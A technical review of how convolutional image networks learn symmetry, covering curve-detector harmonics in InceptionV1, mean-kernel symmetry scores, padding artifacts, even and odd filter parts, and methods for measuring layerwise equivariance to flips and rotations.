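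Fel and colleagues first tested the method on mixtures of known shapes. Single blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder given as many directions as the shape required. The test favoured the method because the data were sums of a few low-dimensional shapes, as the method assumes.

In InceptionV1, one block of 16 dimensions responded to drawn curves at every orientation and reconstructed the loop as one connected piece. Fel and colleagues conclude that individual units and ordinary autoencoder features split a single continuous structure into fragments.

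Fel and colleagues then analysed the loop by splitting the block's output, as a function of the curve's orientation θ, into harmonics. The first harmonic varies as cos θ and sin θ and repeats after 360 degrees. The second varies as cos 2θ and sin 2θ and repeats after 180 degrees, the third repeats after 120, and so on. The first three contain 89% of the variation. Any repeating function is a sum of harmonics, so they checked whether noise could have produced the higher ones. They kept the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest with an equal amount of random noise and passed the result through the same block.

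The last row of this table gives the corresponding figures for the idealised family of ten curve units, whose responses follow cos 2d:

| Share of the variation (%) | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response to the curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Reconstruction by the block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| First harmonic plus noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
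| Idealised curve units | 45 | 31 | 16 | 6 |

The control rules out noise. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun go further and describe the harmonics as symmetries that the network has learned. The idealised units suggest that narrow tuning is a simpler explanation. A narrow bump contains higher harmonics as well as the first, and if all the units in a family have bumps of the same shape, the family has the same mixture of harmonics as one unit. Ten curve detectors with no 180-degree symmetry would therefore produce a second harmonic of about the size that Fel and colleagues measured in the network. A stronger control would compare the block with a simulated family of narrowly tuned units.

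Fel and colleagues also propose that some of the families Olah and colleagues described repeat after 180 degrees because the units in those families take input from the second harmonic of the curve loop. This is possible, and the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a would strengthen the second harmonic there, because a response at both θ and θ + 180° adds to the even harmonics and reduces the odd ones. But a straight line looks the same after a half-turn, so line detectors would repeat after 180 degrees even if they had no connection with the curve block. To distinguish the two explanations, one could remove the second harmonic from the layer's activity and check whether the units that repeat after 180 degrees stop responding.

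## The symmetry of average kernels, and filters split into even and odd parts

Sparse dictionaries and drawn curves reveal the symmetry of individual features, but they take much more work than averaging a layer's kernels, which requires only the weights. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) computed this average and measured how symmetric it was. In VGG, Inception and many other networks, rotating or reflecting the average barely changes it, although individual kernels favour particular directions.

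Here a kernel is the grid of weights between one input channel and one unit. A layer with 256 input channels and 256 units therefore has 65,536 kernels. If each is 3×3, their average, the mean kernel, is also 3×3.

### A score for the mean kernel

A square has eight symmetries, which form its dihedral group. One leaves everything in place, three are rotations (by 90, 180 and 270 degrees), and four are reflections (left to right, top to bottom and across the two diagonals). Alsallakh and colleagues scale the mean kernel K to unit length, which gives K̂. They then apply each of the seven transformations T that move something and measure the distance between the result and K̂:

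S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖.

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching weights. It is 0 if the transformation leaves the kernel unchanged and 2 if it turns the kernel into its negative.

For example, the Sobel kernel, a standard hand-designed edge detector, has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). Reflecting it top to bottom changes nothing, so that distance is 0. A half-turn and a left-right reflection both negate it, so those distances are 2. The other four transformations turn it into a detector for horizontal edges, which has an inner product of zero with the original, so each of those distances is √2. The total is 4 + 4√2, or about 9.66, and S is 1 − 9.66/14, or about 0.31. The Laplacian kernel, the 3×3 centre-surround filter with 4 at its centre, is unchanged by all seven transformations, so it scores 1.

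For comparison, the score can't fall below about 0.24, and a 3×3 kernel of random weights scores about 0.4 on average. By this measure, an edge detector is therefore less symmetric than a random kernel.

### Where the symmetry appears

In VGG-16 and InceptionV3, both trained on ImageNet, the first layer scores lower than the rest. Scores also tend to rise with depth, especially in VGG networks. VGG-16 doesn't show the effect before training, when its weights are random.

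Symmetry also depends on the training task. Alsallakh and colleagues found consistently high symmetry in networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, CIFAR and Places365. A VGG-16 trained to read house numbers had high symmetry scores in all but a few layers, while one trained to count the heads in an image did not.

Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that symmetric kernels help when rotating an image doesn't change its class, and may not help in tasks such as recognising letters. Some of their examples fit this poorly. The digit network is mostly symmetric, although rotating a 6 turns it into a 9. The head counter is not, even though its count should stay the same when a photograph is rotated. A VGG network trained on sound recordings also has symmetric mean kernels after its first layer, although flipping its input, a spectrogram (a plot of frequency against time), would change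 the sound. The head counter is a single publicly shared model, however, so its low scores may have another cause.

Randomly flipping training images left to right increased the symmetry, and drastically shrinking the network reduced it, though neither observation comes with detailed results.

### How averaging hides asymmetry

Suppose B is a symmetric kernel, such as a blur, and G is an edge detector. The kernels B + G and B − G are both lopsided, but their average is B, which scores 1. Likewise, averaging any kernel with all of its rotated and mirrored copies gives a perfectly symmetric result, so the orientations in a complete rotated family can't be recovered from the mean kernel. An exact opposite-polarity pair contributes nothing to the mean kernel, because its two kernels sum to zero.

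The kernels don't have to be exact copies of B for their mean to score high. Suppose each of 65,536 kernels is B plus an equally strong edge detector that points in a random direction. Averaging shrinks the edge detectors to about 1/256 of the strength of B, so the mean kernel scores above 0.99. Yet the edge detector accounts for half of each kernel's energy (the sum of its squared weights).

This also explains why the mean kernel of an untrained layer isn't symmetric. Random weights average to zero, so the symmetric parts of the kernels cancel as quickly as the antisymmetric parts, and the mean is another random kernel. To produce a symmetric mean, training would then have to give the kernels a symmetric part in common and avoid favouring any direction overall.

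The first layer's low score also fits this account. VGG-16 has only 192 first-layer kernels, and any opposite-polarity pairs among them would cancel almost completely. Scaling the average to unit length then magnifies the small remainder. Very small networks could show less symmetry for a similar reason, since they have fewer kernels to average.

All of this is an inference from the arithmetic. Alsallakh and colleagues did not test whether pairs or rotated families produce the symmetry.

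A theoretical result makes the inference more plausible. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) analyses a simplified convolutional network that learns to imitate another network. If reflecting the inputs doesn't change their statistics, reversing the kernels of both networks doesn't change the course of learning. By the same reasoning, a network trained on photographs should be equally likely to learn a kernel or its mirror image, if mirroring the photographs doesn't change their labels. The average over many kernels would then be close to mirror-symmetric, even if the individual kernels are not.

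There is also direct evidence that asymmetries in individual kernels matter for accuracy. In *CSCNN*, Li, Louri and colleagues replaced each kernel in a trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, with the average of itself and a copy rotated by 180°. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 71.6%.

### Uneven padding skews the average

Most of ResNet-18's mean kernels are symmetric, but the symmetry score drops sharply at a few layers, mainly those that move their kernels two pixels at a time. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, had already traced such drops to zero padding, the border of zeros that a layer adds around its input so that its output doesn't shrink.

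For example, suppose a row of eight values occupies positions 1 to 8, with padding zeros at positions 0 and 9. A kernel three positions wide that moves two at a time covers positions 0–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, so it includes the left zero but not the right one. With nine values, the right zero is at position 10, and a fifth window covering positions 8–10 includes it.

ImageNet networks usually take images 224 pixels wide. In a ResNet, the input to each of the five layers that shrink the image then has an even width, so their kernels cover padding only at the left and top. The weights adapt to this imbalance during training. An image 225 pixels wide gives an odd width at all five layers (225, 113, 57, 29 and 15). Retraining with this size, without adding image content, made the mean kernels much more symmetric and raised the accuracy of five ImageNet networks by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. VGG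 networks don't have this problem because they shrink their maps by max pooling without padding.

Zero padding can also cause detection failures. *Mind the Pad* describes a traffic-light detector that missed a clearly visible light whenever it fell in a certain horizontal band of the image. Mirroring the content at the border instead of adding zeros let the detector find lights there.

In their 2025 paper, Alsallakh and colleagues tested a repair on a segmentation network, which assigns a label to every pixel. The network was built on ResNet-50, whose mean kernels also have sharp drops in symmetry. They retrained it with partial convolution, which treats positions outside the image as missing and rescales the sum to compensate. Flip consistency rose from 91.42% to 93.61%. This is the share of pixels that get the same label whether the image is flipped before labelling or the labels are flipped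 afterwards. The equivalent measure for shifted images rose from 95.42% to 98.06%, so the share of inconsistent pixels fell by more than half. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 60.5% to 60.7% on the standard overlap measure. Both versions were trained with random flips and crops, so augmentation alone had not removed the inconsistency.

Partial convolution changes the kernels' weights and also their inputs near the border, so the more symmetric weights may account for only part of the gain. The skew disappears when the padding is even, so it is a side effect of the padding and not evidence about photographs.

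### The odd share of a filter's energy

Measuring asymmetry in each kernel before averaging avoids the cancellation. In *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, Frija-Altarac and Toews split a filter f into an even part fₑ and an odd part fₒ. The two parts are at right angles, so their energies add up to the energy of the filter. The odd share is

β² = ‖fₒ‖² / (‖fₑ‖² + ‖fₒ‖²).

They define the even part of a filter as the average of its eight rotated and mirrored versions, and the odd part as the remainder. For a 3×3 filter, the even part is found by replacing the four corner weights with their average, doing the same for the four weights beside the centre, and keeping the centre weight. This definition of "even" is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that a half-turn leave the filter unchanged.

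The Sobel kernel's corner weights average zero, and so do the weights beside its centre. Its even part is therefore zero and β² is 1. The Laplacian has no odd part, so β² is 0. A line filter shows how the two definitions differ:

| 3×3 kernel | S | Odd share β² (eight symmetries) | Odd share (half-turn only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical line, three rows of (−1, 2, −1) | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0 |
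| Sobel | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| Random weights, on average | about 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

A half-turn leaves the line filter unchanged, but a quarter turn doesn't, so half of its energy counts as odd under the stricter definition.

For any kernel, the seven squared distances in S add up to 16β², so a mean kernel with S close to 1 has almost no odd energy. But the odd share of the mean kernel can be far below the average odd share of the individual kernels. Comparing the two shares in each layer would show how much asymmetry averaging removes.

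### How a rectified odd filter moves content

Frija-Altarac and Toews focus mainly on what the two parts do to an image. Applied to a row with one lit pixel (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the even filter [1, 1, 1] gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which is more spread out but still centred on the same position. The odd filter [1, 0, −1] gives 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The 1 appears to the right of the lit pixel because the filter's positive weight is one place to the left of its centre. The ReLU removes the −1, leaving the original pixel moved one place to the right.

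Applying the same odd filter again moves the pixel one place further, while applying the negated filter moves it back. Frija-Altarac and Toews call these effects translation and vibration, and they call the spreading caused by even filters diffusion. Without the ReLU, the negative copy would remain on the other side.

In general, a lit pixel moves by the distance from the filter's centre to the centre of mass of its positive weights, but in the opposite direction. (Frija-Altarac and Toews flip each filter before applying it, so in their examples the pixel moves towards the positive weights.) For the Sobel kernel this distance is one pixel, the furthest a 3×3 filter can move content. But under the stricter definition, some odd parts don't move anything. The odd part of the vertical line filter has positive weights above and below the centre, so the pixel splits in two and its centre of mass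 doesn't move.

The demonstrations apply one filter repeatedly to a single channel. A unit in a trained network adds the responses of many kernels before the ReLU, so movements in different directions can partly cancel. Frija-Altarac and Toews suggest, but did not test, that odd filters explain why the region of the image that influences a unit grows during training.

### Keeping three components out of nine

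Their experiment on trained networks uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a 3×3 kernel as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns. The three with the lowest frequencies are a constant, which is even, and a left-right gradient and a top-bottom gradient, which are both odd.

Frija-Altarac and Toews removed the other six patterns from every 3×3 kernel in trained ResNet50 and VGG16 networks. ImageNet accuracy dropped significantly, but after they trained the remaining coefficients for eight passes through the data, ResNet50 reached 94% of its original accuracy and VGG16 92%. The three patterns they kept had accounted for only 62% of the energy in ResNet50's kernels and 79% in VGG16's.

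Networks trained from the start with restricted kernels gave similar results on CIFAR-100:

| Patterns available | VGG16 accuracy (%) | ResNet20 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant only) | 32.5 | 43.0 |
| 3 (constant and both gradients) | 66.6 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| 9 (ordinary kernels) | 73.0 | 68.1 |

Adding the two gradients helps far more than adding all six of the others. Ordinary networks still make substantial use of those six, since removing them did serious damage until retraining compensated. Retraining can rebuild some of what is missing across layers. For instance, applying a gradient twice gives a line filter. The experiment didn't include a comparison with three other patterns, so part of the recovery may only show how well networks adapt to any restriction. It also left out ResNet50's first layer, which has 7×7 filters.

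### The analogy with relativity

Frija-Altarac and Toews present all of this as an analogy with physics. In special relativity, a particle with mass m and momentum p has an energy E given by

E² = (mc²)² + (pc)²,

where c is the speed of light. They match E to the size of the whole filter, mc² to its even part and pc to its odd part. The ratio β then corresponds to the particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and the furthest a filter can move content in one layer plays the part of the speed limit.

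The similar formulas are weak evidence for a deeper connection, because any two parts at right angles obey Pythagoras's theorem. But the analogy leads to one measurable prediction, that content should move at a fraction β of the maximum speed. Shukla and Toews (2026), in *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information*, tested this by applying 3×3 filters that mix the constant and a gradient ten times to a single lit pixel. The movement matched the prediction at β = 0 and β = 1 and was slightly slower or faster than predicted in between.

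Simple arithmetic explains much of this curve. Up to β² = 0.4, none of the filter's weights is negative, so the movement per layer is the distance from the filter's centre to the centre of mass of its weights, 0.82β/√(1 − β²) pixels. This is 0.47 when β is 0.5 and 0.67 when β is 0.63, so it crosses the relativistic line instead of following it. The agreement also depends on filter size. Filters of 2×2 pixels behaved differently in the 2025 experiments, and 5×5 gradients never reached the maximum speed.

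Shukla and Toews compare repeated blurring with the Schrödinger equation and the expansion of the universe, but state that these comparisons are "not claims of physical identity". They measured movement using artificial patterns, not trained networks. The results with three components don't depend on the analogy, and it doesn't strengthen them.

### Forcing every kernel to be symmetric

Several groups have trained networks in which every kernel is symmetric, a much stronger condition than a symmetric mean. These networks can help show how lopsided the individual kernels in ordinary networks need to be.

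Dzhezyan and Cecotti (2019), in *SymNet*, did this with a small network that has two convolutional layers of 5×5 kernels. They tested it on four sets of handwritten digits, from the Latin, Bangla, Devanagari and Oriya scripts:

| Kernels in both layers | Separate weights per kernel | Latin (%) | Bangla (%) | Devanagari (%) | Oriya (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 25 | 98.23 | 96.64 | 97.00 | 95.52 |
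| Unchanged by all eight symmetries | 6 | 97.21 | 94.33 | 95.61 | 94.34 |
| Unchanged by a half-turn | 13 | 98.00 | 95.97 | 96.79 | 94.72 |
| Negated by a half-turn | 12 | 97.89 | 96.21 | 96.67 | 95.46 |

The last kind reduces the number of convolutional weights from 1,375 to 660 and lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The fully symmetric kernels do worst on every set, though they also have the fewest weights. Purely even kernels and purely odd ones do about equally well, so this task doesn't require a mixture of the two.

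Full symmetry cost far more in a small network for photographs. Dudar and Semenov (2018), in *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks*, trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10:

| Symmetry of every 3×3 kernel | Weights | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95,520 | 93.15 | 68.92 |
| Left-right | 62,280 | 89.92 | 69.72 |
| Left-right and top-bottom | 42,120 | 74.38 | 65.54 |
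| All eight | 32,040 | 63.75 | 58.72 |

Left-right symmetry helped slightly, as one might expect, since a mirrored photograph has the same label. With all eight symmetries, the network couldn't even fit its training images. Dudar and Semenov argue that units with all eight symmetries respond in the same way to edges of every orientation, so later layers get no information about how the edges are oriented relative to one another. An ordinary network with a symmetric mean kernel doesn't have this limitation, because its individual kernels are still oriented.

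The explanation may apply mainly to shallow networks. Agrawal, Sumana and Nandy (2022), in *Symmetric Convolutional Filters*, used fully symmetric kernels throughout the 56-layer ResNet-56, half of them with negative coefficients. This network had about a third as many weights as the ordinary one, and its error on CIFAR-10 was 8.38%, compared with 6.97%. Mixing in kernels with only left-right or only top-bottom symmetry reduced the error to 7.24%, with half as many weights as the ordinary network.

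Agrawal and colleagues also restricted only the first layer of a different network. With 64 fully symmetric filters in that layer, the error was 4.52%, compared with 4.40% for ordinary filters. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the difference may not be meaningful. Centre-surround filters can evidently serve as a first layer when later layers can build oriented detectors from them, as they do in the networks with a retina-like bottleneck.

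Making kernels symmetric under a half turn lowers accuracy little, if at all, even on ImageNet. Li and colleagues averaged each kernel with its half-turned copy, then retrained the networks with the symmetry in place. Accuracy went from 68.5% to 68.6% for VGG-16 and from 69.2% to 68.6% for ResNet-18, and stayed at 57.2% for AlexNet. The method removes nearly half the weights in each layer it applies to. It skips layers that move their kernels more than one pixel at a time, including the first layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18. VGG-16 has no such layers, so it classified photographs as well as before with no convolutional filters that were odd under a half turn.

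## Flips and rotations measured layer by layer

Designers can force a network's kernels to be symmetric, but inferring symmetric layers from a network's behaviour is harder. A trained network that gives a photograph and its mirror image the same label may or may not have symmetric early layers. Inspecting one channel at a time can't show whether they are symmetric, because flipping the image can move activity from one channel to another.

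### A flip that swaps two channels

Take a layer with two filters, A = [2, −1] and B = [−1, 2], each followed by a ReLU. They are mirror images but not negatives of each other. These are their responses to a row of four pixels and to the same row reversed:

| Filter | Row 0, 1, 1, 1 | Mirrored row 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A = [2, −1] | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| B = [−1, 2] | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Channel A's response to the mirrored row is the reverse of channel B's response to the original row, and vice versa. The layer therefore satisfies f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right reverses each map and swaps the two channels. Someone who compared channel A only with itself would wrongly conclude that the layer isn't equivariant.

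The next layer has to respect the swap. A unit that gives A and B equal weights produces a map that simply reverses when the image does. If a unit has weight 3 on A and 1 on B, the layer also needs a unit with weights 1 and 3. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, write the general condition as

τ(ψ) = P₁ψP₀,

where ψ holds all the filters of a layer, τ mirrors each of them, and P₀ and P₁ reorder the input and output channels. This is the rule that Olah and colleagues found in rotated families, applied to flips. A channel that P leaves in place is its own partner.

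### Fitting a linear map

An older method doesn't look for partners at all. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, searched for a matrix M and a vector b that predict a layer's activations for a transformed image from its activations for the original:

φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x) + b.

The same M and b must work for every image. For a convolutional layer, the map moves each response to the position where the transformation puts it, then mixes the channels with small filters. To test a map, Lenc and Vedaldi gave AlexNet transformed photographs, used the map to undo the transformation at one layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet's top-1 error on untransformed photographs was 43%.

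| Layer where the map is applied | Horizontal flip: error (%) | Vertical flip: error (%) | 90° rotation: error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| conv1 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| conv3 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| conv5 | 44 | 51 | 53 |

A linear map at conv1 almost completely undoes a vertical flip or a 90-degree rotation, although AlexNet performs poorly on such images without the map. Maps at deeper layers recover less.

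Lenc and Vedaldi also counted the channels whose responses a flip moves to mirrored positions but otherwise barely changes. They replaced parts of the map with "copy this channel" until classification got more than 5% worse. By this count, 54% of channels are invariant to horizontal flips in conv1, 62% in conv3 and 99.6% in conv5. AlexNet's output can thus be insensitive to horizontal flips even though many of its early channels are not. For quarter turns, the share of invariant channels falls from 44% in conv1 to 22% in conv5.

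A good linear fit is weaker evidence of symmetric filters than it seems, partly because Lenc and Vedaldi fitted the maps to responses before the ReLU. For example, on a two-pixel image (x₁, x₂), the filters [1, 0] and [1, 1] give the responses r₁ = x₁ and r₂ = x₁ + x₂. Flipping the image changes these to r₂ − r₁ and r₂, so an exact linear map exists even though the layer has no mirrored copy of [1, 0].

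This map no longer exists after the ReLU. If pixel values can be negative, as they can be once the average brightness is subtracted, the images (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.25) both give the rectified output (0, 0), while their mirror images give (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0). The map would have to send (0, 0) to both of these outputs, which no function can do.

The training objective also matters. From conv3 onwards, Lenc and Vedaldi got the best classification by training the map to produce correct labels. Maps trained to reproduce the activations matched them more closely but classified worse. A low classification error in the table therefore doesn't mean the map reproduces the layer's response to the transformed image.

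### Matching each channel with a partner

Bökman and Kahl restrict the search by using a property of the ReLU. If an invertible linear change before the ReLU has the same effect as one after it, both must be the same reordering of channels, possibly with positive rescaling. In a ReLU network whose layers are all equivariant, a flip can therefore only swap and rescale channels. Their test ignores rescaling and has four steps:

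1. Mirror every filter in a trained network.
2. Match each channel of the mirrored copy with the original channel that responds most similarly across the training images, and reorder the copy accordingly.
3. Average the weights of the two networks, then rescale each channel to restore its usual mean and variance.
4. Measure the accuracy of the averaged network.

The barrier is the loss of accuracy as a share of the two networks' average accuracy. If every layer is exactly equivariant and the matching is correct, the reordered copy is identical to the original and the barrier is zero.

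Bökman and Kahl trained several versions of VGG11, an 11-layer network, on CIFAR-10. They trained 24 copies of each version and discarded failed runs. Some versions were trained with an invariance loss, which penalizes the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. The invariance error below is the size of that difference relative to the outputs.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Invariance error | Barrier (%) |
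|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped training images | 87.9 | 0.410 | 5.0 |
| Flipped training images | 90.1 | 0.282 | 4.0 |
| Flips, invariance loss after a fifth of training | 90.2 | 0.126 | 1.3 |
| Flips, invariance loss throughout | 89.2 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| Equivariant by design | 89.9 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

Separately trained networks also learn similar filters, so these figures need a baseline. Merging two ordinary networks gave a barrier of 5.1%, so an ordinary network is only a little closer to its own mirror image than to another network. The difference was much larger for networks trained with the invariance loss. Merging two of them gave a barrier of 3.7%, while merging one with its own mirror image gave 0.2%. In the first layer of one such network, each filter was either nearly mirror-symmetric or nearly the mirror image of another filter.

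The most accurate network, at 91.5%, had only its first two convolutional layers equivariant by design and was trained with an invariance loss added partway through. Full equivariance may waste capacity in the first layer. Bökman and Kahl's design gives every filter a mirrored partner, so a filter that is already symmetric gets a useless duplicate.

On ImageNet, merging a standard ResNet-50 with its mirror image lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. Earlier work had found a drop of 20 points when merging two separately trained ResNet-50s. Adding an invariance loss reduced the relative barrier from 3.8% to 0.5%. The barrier fell below 0.01% with images 225 pixels wide, which avoid the uneven padding that skews mean kernels.

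However, approximate invariance at the output poorly predicted the behavior of the individual layers. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, had a lower invariance error than the standard ResNet-50 (0.17 against 0.23) but a barrier of 16.6%.

Errors in the matching can make a network look less symmetric than it is. Even in networks that are equivariant by design, where the right partners are known, the method sometimes picked the wrong ones, mainly because many filters had weights of zero. The barrier also describes the network as a whole, so a high value doesn't show which layer is responsible.

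### The Lie derivative

For transformations that can be arbitrarily small, such as rotations and shifts, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how quickly equivariance starts to fail. They rotate the image by a small angle t, apply the network, rotate the output back, and calculate how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

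Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

This is zero for every image if f is equivariant. Class scores have no orientation to undo, so for a classifier the derivative measures how fast the scores drift as the image turns. If a layer h feeds a layer f, the chain rule splits the total into a part for each:

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

where df describes how strongly f amplifies small changes in its input.

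In convolutional networks, much of the error for small shifts came from downsampling and nonlinearities. The ReLU preserves equivariance exactly for whole-pixel shifts, but it puts sharp corners into smooth patterns. These corners contain detail too fine for the pixel grid, which causes aliasing. For instance, a wave with five cycles across eight samples looks the same as one with three cycles, and the apparent wave moves left when the real one moves right.

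The method can't measure flips, because no sequence of small rotations and shifts turns an image into its mirror image. It also requires an assumption about how a hidden layer's output should transform. Gruver and colleagues rotate each channel's map without exchanging channels, so their method counts even a family of filters that are exact rotated copies of one another as an error. The chain rule holds under any such assumption, so the total across layers is still correct, but the method can wrongly attribute an error to one layer for exchanging channels and an opposite error to the next layer that cancels it.

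Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, demonstrated the problem using networks designed to be exactly equivariant to rotation. With this assumption about the outputs, the Lie derivative detected equivariance in none of them. Their alternative calculates the similarity between a layer's responses to each pair of images, repeats this for the transformed images, and compares the two sets of similarities. Swapping channels doesn't affect the result.

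They also tested a version based on mutual information, which measures how well a filter's outputs for an image and its rotated copy determine each other. On all 65,536 possible 4×4 binary images, the Laplacian scored 1 for every quarter turn. The Sobel kernel scored 0.20 for a quarter turn and 1 for a half-turn, which negates its response, even though this relationship was not built into the measure.

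A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance in this version. A score of 1 doesn't prove that the filters form a regular family, because any layer that loses no information about the image would score 1, even with irregular filters.

### When an invariant network must have equivariant layers

A network can be invariant to flips without having equivariant layers. In the simplest of Bökman and Kahl's examples, the next layer ignores a unit's output, so the unit's filter can have any shape. In another, every input image contains a certain shape in both orientations. The network can then detect just one orientation and still give each image and its mirror image the same label, but it would fail on other images.

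Equivariant layers can even be a disadvantage when a network is small. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit and no biases might have to approximate |x|, which doesn't change when x changes sign. The hidden layer is equivariant only if its weight is zero, and then the output is always zero. A non-equivariant unit, max(0, x), is right for all positive inputs, so it halves the average error if both signs are equally common. With two hidden units, the network can learn an opposite-polarity pair, which is equivariant and computes |x| exactly.

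Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that such exceptions disappear under certain assumptions. If a network is exactly equivariant as a whole and its parameters are identifiable, some choice of weights computes the same function and makes every layer equivariant. Parameters are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by changes that cancel between layers, such as reordering one layer's units and the next layer's inputs to match. The theorem allows for inactive and duplicate units, which one can remove without changing the function.

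In a network that is invariant to flips, mirroring all the first-layer filters and changing nothing else gives a new network that computes, for any image, what the old one would compute for the mirror image. By invariance this is the same output, so the old and new weights compute the same function. If the weights are identifiable, the two sets differ only by changes that cancel between layers. When reordering is the only such change, every first-layer filter must have its mirror image in the layer, and the later weights must be consistent with the same reordering.

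Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with tanh units and some other nonlinearities, but the question remains open for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that a pair of channels with opposite polarity can pass a signed response through the ReLU unchanged, which lets the network represent a flip by mixing channels instead of reordering them. The theory also doesn't cover skip connections. The theorem therefore hasn't been proved for AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 or ResNet.

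The theorem doesn't apply to approximate symmetry either, which is usually all that trained networks have. The proof needs the mirrored and original weights to compute exactly the same function. If their outputs differ by even 1%, identifiability no longer implies anything about the weights, and the theorem doesn't bound how asymmetric the layers could be. It also doesn't predict whether a layer will use symmetric filters or mirrored pairs.

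Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theory by training small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, using an equivariance loss in the second half of training. Networks with tanh in the first layer learned symmetric filters and pairs of mirrored filters, sometimes with one of the pair also negated. The theory predicts this, because negating a tanh unit's input negates its output.

An autoencoder with GELU activations, trained to reproduce its input, learned many filters that had a negated but unmirrored copy. Shahverdi and colleagues attribute these pairs to the benefit of passing the image through the nonlinearity unchanged. This would give the pairs a use besides detecting edges of both polarities, but the evidence is a visual inspection of a few networks.

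### What raises learned equivariance

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) used a simpler form of channel matching in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* to find out what makes layers more equivariant. They compared each channel's response to a rotated or shifted image with the original image's maps in the same layer, transformed the same way, and chose the channel whose map correlated best. Several channels can share one match, which the reordering that Bökman and Kahl require does not allow.

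One experiment trained a seven-layer network on handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because of their rotational symmetries. In one version all the digits were upright, in another they were randomly rotated by quarter turns, and in a third they were rotated and the network also had to report the rotation. The early and middle layers were about equally equivariant to rotation in all three versions. They were much more equivariant than invariant, so the network had mostly learned rotated copies of features in separate channels. So early layers can learn rotated features without rotated training images or a task that benefits from ignoring rotation.

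In a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, random crops and RandAugment (a mixture of random distortions) did increase equivariance to shifts from the middle layers onwards. Horizontal flips had no clear effect. *SEIS* (2026), which uses a different measure, also found that data augmentation increased both equivariance and invariance.

Bruintjes and colleagues also trained versions of a 40-layer residual network with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels, and the intermediate layers of the wider ones were less equivariant to shifts. They suggest this is because small networks need a more efficient representation. The measure itself probably doesn't explain the result, because a wider layer offers more candidates for the best match, which would tend to raise its score by chance.

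They also compared four convolutional networks with a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, a network that has neither sliding filters nor attention. The intermediate layers of the convolutional networks were more equivariant to both shifts and rotations. Across these six networks, equivariance to shifts in the early and middle layers was somewhat correlated with ImageNet accuracy, but equivariance to rotation was not.

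Gruver and colleagues seem to disagree on both capacity and architecture. Among 410 trained classifiers, the more accurate ones were more equivariant, and convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant than transformers of the same accuracy. Using a larger model, more training data or a better training recipe reduced equivariance error more than adding an anti-aliasing blur.

However, these comparisons concern the final output. Bruintjes and colleagues found that width made no difference at the output, and that the vision transformer had the highest rotation score of the six networks after its final pooling step. A network can therefore have irregular intermediate layers and still respond consistently at the output.

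### One matrix for every quarter turn

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) train a sparse autoencoder to find the same features in an image and its rotated copies, then learn a separate linear map, the matrix M, that describes how a quarter turn changes the activations. Applying M two or three times should reproduce the effect of two or three quarter turns. Unlike the group crosscoder's dictionary, the autoencoder's dictionary doesn't grow with the number of transformations.

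Erdogan and Lucic report that M explains over 97% of the variance in activations that results from rotating the input. That holds for three networks tested on synthetic images of simple shapes, but the figure is easy to misread. It measures how well M predicts the rotated image's activations as a whole, and simply reusing the original activations already gives a high score in some networks. The last column shows how much of the remaining error M removes:

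| Network and images | Variance explained without M (%) | With M (%) | Remaining error removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 17.6 | 99.3 | 99 |
| Fully connected autoencoder, shapes | 66.8 | 99.8 | 99 |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 95.0 | 98.1 | 62 |
| ConvNeXt, galaxies | 90.8 | 94.2 | 37 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 77.7 | 88.3 | 48 |

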